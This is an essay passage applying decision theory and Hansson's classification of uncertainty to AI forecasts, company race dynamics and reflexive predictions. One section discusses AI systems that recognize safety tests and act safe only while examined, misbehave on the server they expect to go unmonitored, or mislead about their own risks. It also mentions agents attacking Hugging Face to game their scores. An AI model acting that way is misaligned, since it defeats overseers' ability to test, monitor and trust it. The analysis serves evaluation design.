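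More benchmark scores would help to tell a jump from a steeper slope, but perhaps not for long. Models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. More data may not narrow the forecast either. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence would reduce its uncertainty about automated coding. The project replied that it should on average, but that the plausible dates would spread over more years if progress looked slower than expected.

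## Where the classification fits AI development poorly

The forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 applies only if nobody slows AI development, and some of the people who could slow it also supplied data for the forecast. Anthropic's leaders know better than outsiders how fast their models are improving, but they can't know how long they will delay a model they haven't started training, because they haven't decided.

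Hansson illustrated the four components of great uncertainty with environmental decisions, such as what to do with nuclear waste. AI development differs from nuclear waste because companies compete, people react to forecasts, and AI systems may behave better when inspected. Some assumptions that are harmless for waste therefore cause problems for AI.

### Prediction and intention

Decision theorists usually define uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. In his 2017 article, Hansson points out that people also call themselves uncertain when they haven't made a decision. A woman may be uncertain whether a book is a translation and whether she will read it. She can look up whether it is a translation, but she has to decide whether to read it. Hansson calls uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and agentive if it exists because the agent hasn't decided. Uncertainty about the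 same question can be epistemic for one person and agentive for another. For example, a student doesn't know what grade she will get, while her teacher hasn't yet chosen it.

People can also be unsure which kind of uncertainty they face. Hansson's example is someone who has just decided to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a 12-month card. Suppose the card costs $600 and a single visit costs $10. The card saves her $440 if she keeps to her plan and makes 104 visits, but wastes $450 if she gives up after 15. If she thinks she controls what she will do, she can buy the card and resolve to go. If she instead predicts her behavior as she would a stranger's, she will remember that most beginners give up, and she will buy the card only if she thinks her chance of persisting is above about 51 percent. Buying the card may also make her more likely to go. Hansson thinks both approaches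 are reasonable in her case.

A company leader who says "we will have an automated AI researcher by March 2028" is partly predicting whether the methods will work and partly announcing how much the company intends to spend. Suppose the leader thinks the project has an 80 percent chance of success with full funding and 30 percent with half. Having chosen full funding, the leader will say 80 percent. An outsider might agree about the technology and give a lower number only because they doubt the company will keep up the funding. If they think there is a 60 percent chance of full funding and a 40 percent chance of half, they should say 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30, or 60 percent.

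Hansson notes that an outsider can't control the agent's decisions and so always treats the uncertainty as epistemic. An official should therefore treat the leader's plans as evidence and check how often the company has carried out earlier ones. Todd found that "six months" from a company leader usually means 6 to 18 months. This helps with the check, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from technical problems and how much from changed plans.

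AI companies' promises to stop training if a model looks dangerous need more suspicion. Hansson imagines a secret agent, Pat, who resolves never to give anything away under torture. Relying on this resolution, she volunteers for a dangerous mission, although she knows more secrets than the other agents who could go. Pat should have tried to predict how she would behave under torture, since torture is meant to break resolutions. Similarly, a company that has promised to stop may be under pressure to continue when a rival is a few weeks behind and investors are waiting for a product.

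People can also make the opposite mistake. In another of Hansson's examples, a woman who wants to stay faithful to her partner accepts one drink after another from a man in a bar, and excuses herself by thinking that it is meaningless to try to control what happens. A leader who calls the AI race inevitable while running one of the companies in it may be making a similar excuse, though one company has less control over the race than the woman has over her own actions.

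To the official, the leader's undecided plans are one more uncertainty about consequences, so the classification can accommodate them. But this doesn't help the leader, who has to decide as well as forecast, or tell the official how to talk to the company. Hansson observes that doctors tell smokers they can quit if they try, and after a failure stop talking about willpower and look for circumstances to change. A regulator could likewise insist that a company is able to keep its promise, and still prepare for it to break that promise.

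### Two companies, one slowdown

In a decision table, the rows are one decision maker's options and the columns are everyone else's choices. In the table below, two AI companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the utilities are invented.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8 for each | 0 for A, 10 for B |
| A races | 10 for A, 0 for B | 4 for each |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 4, though each would get 8 if both slowed down.

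Neither company can choose the joint slowdown alone. Company A can choose a row, but only A and B together, or a government with power over both, can choose a cell. Whether the joint slowdown is an option therefore depends on who is deciding, and Hansson's 2017 list of what can be missing from a decision doesn't include the decision maker.

A fairly small change in the payoffs can change the problem. Suppose a government fines each company 3 for racing. Racing is then worth 7 against a company that slows down and 1 against one that races. If q is the probability that the other company slows down, slowing down is worth 8q and racing is worth 7q + (1 − q), or 6q + 1. Slowing down is therefore better if q is above 50 percent. With a fine of 5, slowing down would be better whatever the other company did. The payoffs would change in the same way if each company came to believe that racing was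 dangerous enough to itself to lower its payoff by 3 or 5. Evidence about safety could therefore make a joint slowdown possible without any new law.

A can still treat B's choice as an ordinary column and give it a probability. This works in the original table, where A should race whatever the probability. It works less well with the fine of 3, because B is making the same calculation about A. The probability that B slows down depends on what B expects of A, which depends on what B thinks A expects of B. The companies will both slow down if they expect a slowdown from each other, and both race if they expect a race. Knowing more about the technology wouldn't show which will happen. Decision theory in a wide sense can deal with such cases, since it includes game theory, which was developed for them, but an analyst who draws up a table for only one company will miss the problem.

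### Forecasts that change what they predict

With the fine of 3 in place, a respected forecaster could decide the outcome. If the forecaster announces a 90 percent chance that each company will slow down, and both companies believe it, both slow down. If the forecaster announces 10 percent and they believe it, both race. Either forecast would look accurate afterward. Such forecasts are self-fulfilling, like a rumor that a bank will fail, which makes its customers withdraw their money. Other forecasts are self-defeating. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed, many take another route and the road stays clear.

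In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), the difference depends on how people respond to one another. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. The two companies under the fine are trackers. A charity is a hermit if it funds safety research only when it expects everyone else to neglect it. A forecast that nobody will fund such research could lead the charity to fund it, which would make the forecast wrong.

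A self-defeating forecast seems impossible to get right. Suppose publishing an estimate f of the risk of an AI disaster makes people more careful, so that the true risk becomes 0.4 − 0.5f.

| Published estimate | True risk after publication |
|---|---|
| 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 26.7% | 26.7% |

A forecaster publishes a risk estimate of 40 percent, and people's reaction lowers the risk to 20 percent. If the forecaster corrects the estimate to 20, people relax and the risk rises to 30. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani recall in *Reflexive Prediction*, their reply to a critic, that this endless chain of corrections once led people to think that correct public predictions in the social sciences might be impossible. But the forecaster can look for an estimate that remains correct after people react to it. In this example, publishing an estimate f makes the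 risk 0.4 − 0.5f, so the estimate is correct when f = 0.4 − 0.5f, which is about 0.27.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani proved that at least one such estimate exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast and stays within limits. For a probability, a square can show why, with the published estimate along the bottom and the true risk up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge shows how the true risk responds to the estimate. A forecast is accurate wherever this curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve can't begin below the diagonal or end above it, so the two must meet somewhere. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Herbert Simon used in the same year to reach a similar conclusion about election polls.

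The proof doesn't show where the curve is. Palacio-Vera points out that finding the right figure requires knowing how everyone will react, including how many people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist that no forecaster ever finds. Trial and error works only if the reaction is mild. If the true risk were 0.9 − 1.5f, where f is the published forecast, the accurate estimate would be 36 percent, but a forecaster who started at 40 and kept correcting would publish 30, then 45, then 22.5, then about 56, moving further from 36 each time. Even if the reaction is mild, there may be no second trial for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

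The proof also fails if the reaction has a jump. Suppose a law pauses AI training whenever the official estimate reaches 25 percent, and the risk is 40 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one. Every estimate below 25 percent is then too low, and every estimate of 25 percent or more is too high. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, similarly found that in models of whole economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on very narrow data.

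Others are more optimistic. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintains that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists in principle. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them. This needn't conflict with the pause law example if accuracy means accuracy on average. Suppose many countries had such a law, and in each a forecaster tossed a coin to choose between publishing 24.9 percent and 25.1 percent. About half the countries would then have a risk of 40 percent and the rest a risk of 10 percent. Disasters would happen in about 25 percent of the countries, as forecast, but the estimate for each country would be far off, so it would be of little use to an official responsible for only one.

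*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that Simon's argument rests on assumptions about society rather than on the mathematics of the theorem. This seems right for AI, because nobody has measured how published estimates affect the risk. The evidence that AI forecasts have changed behavior is only suggestive. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that governments use high estimates to justify restrictions. Anthropic delayed a stage of training after Amodei had warned in public that AI agents might soon take over the internet, but the warning and the delay both came after the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have influenced the company more than any forecast. By the beginning of December, Amodei's September warning had led to no new laws.

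Forecasts might even increase the risk. A prediction that powerful AI will arrive soon can attract investors and make rivals hurry. If the risk would be 40 percent with no published forecast, and each percentage point of published risk raised it by 0.2 points, an accurate forecast f would satisfy f = 0.4 + 0.2f, which gives 50 percent. If each published point instead lowered the risk by 0.5 points, the accurate forecast would be about 27 percent. A forecaster who knew the 40 percent starting point, but knew only that the effect of publishing lay somewhere between these two cases, could justify publishing any figure from 27 to 50 percent.

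The best defense is to publish conditional forecasts. "40 percent without a pause and 10 percent with one" stays correct whatever the government does in response. But this works only if people respond by choosing one of the listed policies, and investors and engineers react in many ways that nobody lists. Conditional forecasts also don't solve a problem with scoring. If a warning of 40 percent frightens people into halving the risk and no disaster follows, the Brier penalty is 0.4², or 0.16. Someone who privately predicted both the warning and its effect would have said 20 percent and received a penalty of only 0.04, despite doing nothing to reduce the risk.

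### Systems that respond to their examiners

OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly predicted how their examiners would score them. A decision table would treat a system's behavior as a state of the world, like rain, even though the behavior, unlike rain, can depend on the system's guess about what the decision-maker will do.

The difference matters most in testing. Suppose safe systems pass a test 95 percent of the time and unsafe ones 20 percent of the time, and a company starts with a 10 percent probability that its system is unsafe. The table shows how far that probability falls as the system passes more tests, depending on how many unsafe systems recognize the test and behave like safe ones until it ends.

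| Unsafe systems that recognize tests | One pass | Two passes | Many passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 0.5% | Near 0% |
| Half | 6.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the earlier release example, the company should go ahead only if the probability is below 4.3 percent. One pass is enough if no unsafe system recognizes tests, but no number of passes is enough if half of them do, because repeating the test can't expose a system that recognizes it. The company would then need different evidence, such as a test that the system can't tell from ordinary use.

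The usual way of choosing, which relies on fixed probabilities, would also work poorly against a system that predicts its examiners well. Hansson's textbook retells a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death was expecting him. If the man knows how well Death predicts him, choosing either city gives him a reason to prefer the other, and Hansson calls such a decision unstable. An engineer who can monitor only one of two servers faces a similar problem if a system misbehaves on whichever server it expects her to ignore. If the system predicts her choice correctly 80 percent of the time, she catches it 20 percent of the time. If she tosses a coin that the system can't predict, she catches it half the time. If the probability of misbehavior on each server were fixed, tossing a coin would never be better than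 monitoring the server where misbehavior was more likely.

AI systems can also add rows to the table. Suppose the company's new system proposes the third option from the earlier release example, worth 9 if the system is safe and −5 if it isn't, and supplies both figures. The company gains an option it had missed, but its only source for the −5 is the system itself. Good scores on forecasting questions wouldn't show that the figure is reliable, because they measure how well the system can predict prices or elections, not whether it is honest about itself. An unsafe system is also more likely than a safe one to mislead the company, so the −5 is least trustworthy when the system is unsafe, which is the only case where that figure applies.

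Decision theory can arguably handle these cases without a new kind of uncertainty. The calculations above use ordinary probabilities, and Hansson's columns already include other agents' choices. But the table on testing depends on the share of unsafe systems that recognize tests, which is hard to measure because a system that can recognize a safety test may also recognize a test of that ability.

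### Experts choose what goes on the list

The classification also treats its kinds of uncertainty as separate. But experts have usually written the list of options and outcomes, so anyone who uses the list is relying on the experts before asking how far to trust them.

*Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature* by the science policy researcher Andy Stirling, gives an example. Some compounds of carbon with chlorine or fluorine seemed harmless, and official risk assessments didn't mention that they might damage the ozone layer. According to Stirling, the early warnings came from dissenters. So whether an official's table included the damage depended on whom the official trusted.

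Suppose one engineer tells the company in the release example that going ahead has a 1 percent chance of causing a particular disaster worth −200, which no colleague has listed. If the engineer is right, going ahead is worth about 4.6, as in the earlier calculation for "something else." If the engineer is wrong, it is worth 6.7. Waiting is worth 5.52, so the two options tie when the company gives the engineer a 57 percent chance of being right. The chance the company gives the engineer of being right both measures its trust in a person and helps determine the probability of an outcome, so it belongs under two of Hansson's headings.

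Probabilities depend on experts in the same way. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave a tiny range of uncertainty or none, so an official who read only one of these would have thought the question nearly settled. Yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

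Carpenter and colleagues observe that even counting harms requires methods that people must first develop. Doctors can record liver damage from a new drug because they have standard terms, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that took more than a century to develop. People have not yet agreed on what counts as an adverse event from advanced AI. Carpenter and colleagues propose keeping the people who imagine catastrophes apart from the underwriters who estimate them. This would separate some of the work, but the organizers would still have to choose both groups.

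### Do other classifications do better?

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, classify uncertainty by the question asked, by whether the question concerns the actual world or a merely possible one, and by severity, from certainty to ignorance. The question may be what could happen, what is or would be the case, or what would be desirable. They use "option uncertainty" to mean not knowing what an option would lead to, such as whether an umbrella will keep you dry when it may have holes, rather than not knowing which options exist.

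The distinction between actual and possible worlds is useful for AI. Engineers can investigate today whether a finished model is unsafe, which is a question about the actual world, but waiting will not show what would have happened in a merely possible world where AI development had slowed down. Hansson's scheme puts both questions under uncertainty about consequences.

Bradley and Drechsler also argue that people can convert one kind of uncertainty into another, but only by making it more severe. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound. For example, adding "something else" to a list of outcomes replaces doubt about whether the list is complete with guesses about the new entry's probability and utility. A single p(doom) is an extreme case, because it turns doubts about policy, rival companies and the experts themselves into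 doubts about one number. The comparison is loose, since there is no common unit for measuring all kinds of uncertainty, and it applies only to redescribing uncertainty, which people can still reduce by learning something.

*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) classifies uncertainty by where in a model it lies, how severe it is, and whether it comes from a lack of knowledge or from variability in the world. This suits the forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027. METR's estimate that Anthropic's index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before is an input with a statistical range. Whether to extend the trend as a straight line or expect further acceleration is a question about the model's structure. The assumption of "no substantial slowdown" belongs to the context, where one can describe scenarios but hardly calculate their odds. But the paper deliberately describes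 uncertainty as model builders see it, so its classification would help the AI Futures Project more than an official deciding whether to believe the project.

Stirling's grid is simpler. *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* explains that its two dimensions are how much people know about the possible outcomes and how much they know about the likelihoods.

| | Likelihoods well known | Likelihoods poorly known |
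|---|---|---|
| Outcomes well defined | Risk: how often a computer chip fails | Uncertainty: whether a benchmark score passes 90 percent in five years |
| Outcomes disputed or unknown | Ambiguity: whether the near-certain automation of some office work is a harm | Ignorance: what a million copies of a much stronger system would do together |

The grid's main advantage is its cell for ambiguity. Stirling uses "ambiguity" for cases where experts disagree about how to frame the options, outcomes, benefits or harms, while economists use it for unknown probabilities like those in Ellsberg's urn. He adds that science need not lead to a single answer under his kind of ambiguity. For example, three advisers might each rank a pause, a licensing system and no new rules in a different order.

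| Adviser | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Pause | Licensing | No new rules |
| Y | Licensing | No new rules | Pause |
| Z | No new rules | Pause | Licensing |

Two of the three advisers prefer a pause to licensing, two prefer licensing to no new rules, and two prefer no new rules to a pause. Each adviser is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. An official who follows Hansson's advice to side with the majority would get a different answer depending on which pair of policies came up last.

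Stirling wants experts to give officials several reasonable interpretations, each with its assumptions, instead of a negotiated consensus. He cites as a model the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, whose reports include its members' conflicting recommendations and their reasons. When he and his colleagues mapped expert views of genetically modified crops in this way, British civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, but published disagreement would have helped readers of the AI Impacts survey, who could easily take 2047 for an agreed date. The grid still leaves out who is deciding and whether the things it classifies will react.

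Zanotti and colleagues wrote specifically about AI, and their three components of risk show why quite different systems can be dangerous. A system that manages road traffic has a high hazard, because one failure can kill. A recommendation system on a large platform may do little harm to each person but exposes millions, while a robot that looks after elderly people has unusually vulnerable users. All three components are hard to estimate for a general-purpose system, because people keep finding new uses for it. For instance, one can foresee that somebody will get such a system to write malware, but it isn't clear how to estimate the probability of this before many people use the system.

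This division is better for finding safeguards than for sorting kinds of uncertainty. It also suits earthquakes better than AI, because a criminal using an AI system looks for the weakest target, and an AI agent with a goal of its own might do the same. The hazard then depends on who is exposed and vulnerable, so estimating hazard, exposure and vulnerability separately could make the danger look too small. Zanotti and colleagues leave unforeseeable events, and risks that set off other risks, to later work.

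### Overlaps and gaps

A defender of Hansson's scheme could say that it is a checklist, and so doesn't have to put each problem in exactly one place. This is mostly right, since Hansson offers the components as a guide to strategies, and an official who considers an overlooked outcome under two headings loses only a little time.

Overlap causes errors when people assign a number to each heading and add them up. Suppose an official starts with the best estimate of 3 percent, then adds one percentage point for outcomes nobody has listed and another because the experts may be wrong. The total of 5 percent is above the 4.3 percent threshold, so the company should wait. But if the experts are likely to be wrong mainly because they overlook outcomes, the two additions cover the same mistake. The total should then be nearer 4 percent, and the company should go ahead.

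Gaps in a classification are worse than overlaps, and none of these classifications covers all the questions that AI development raises. Adding questions to Hansson's list is easier than replacing it. The new questions would be who could carry out an option, alone or together; how much of the forecast is the forecaster's own plan; what would change if everyone believed the forecast; and whether the system would behave the same way if it could detect that it was being tested.

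The health ministry in the earlier example could use the question about belief. If it announces that AI will handle most consultations by 2032, fewer students may apply to medical school. The country could then run short of family doctors in the 2030s, which would put more pressure on parliament to permit unsupervised AI. The forecast would have helped cause the change the ministry was trying to prepare for. Hansson's scheme covers this effect under uncertainty about consequences, but a ministry that sees its forecast as a description of the future may never look for it there.
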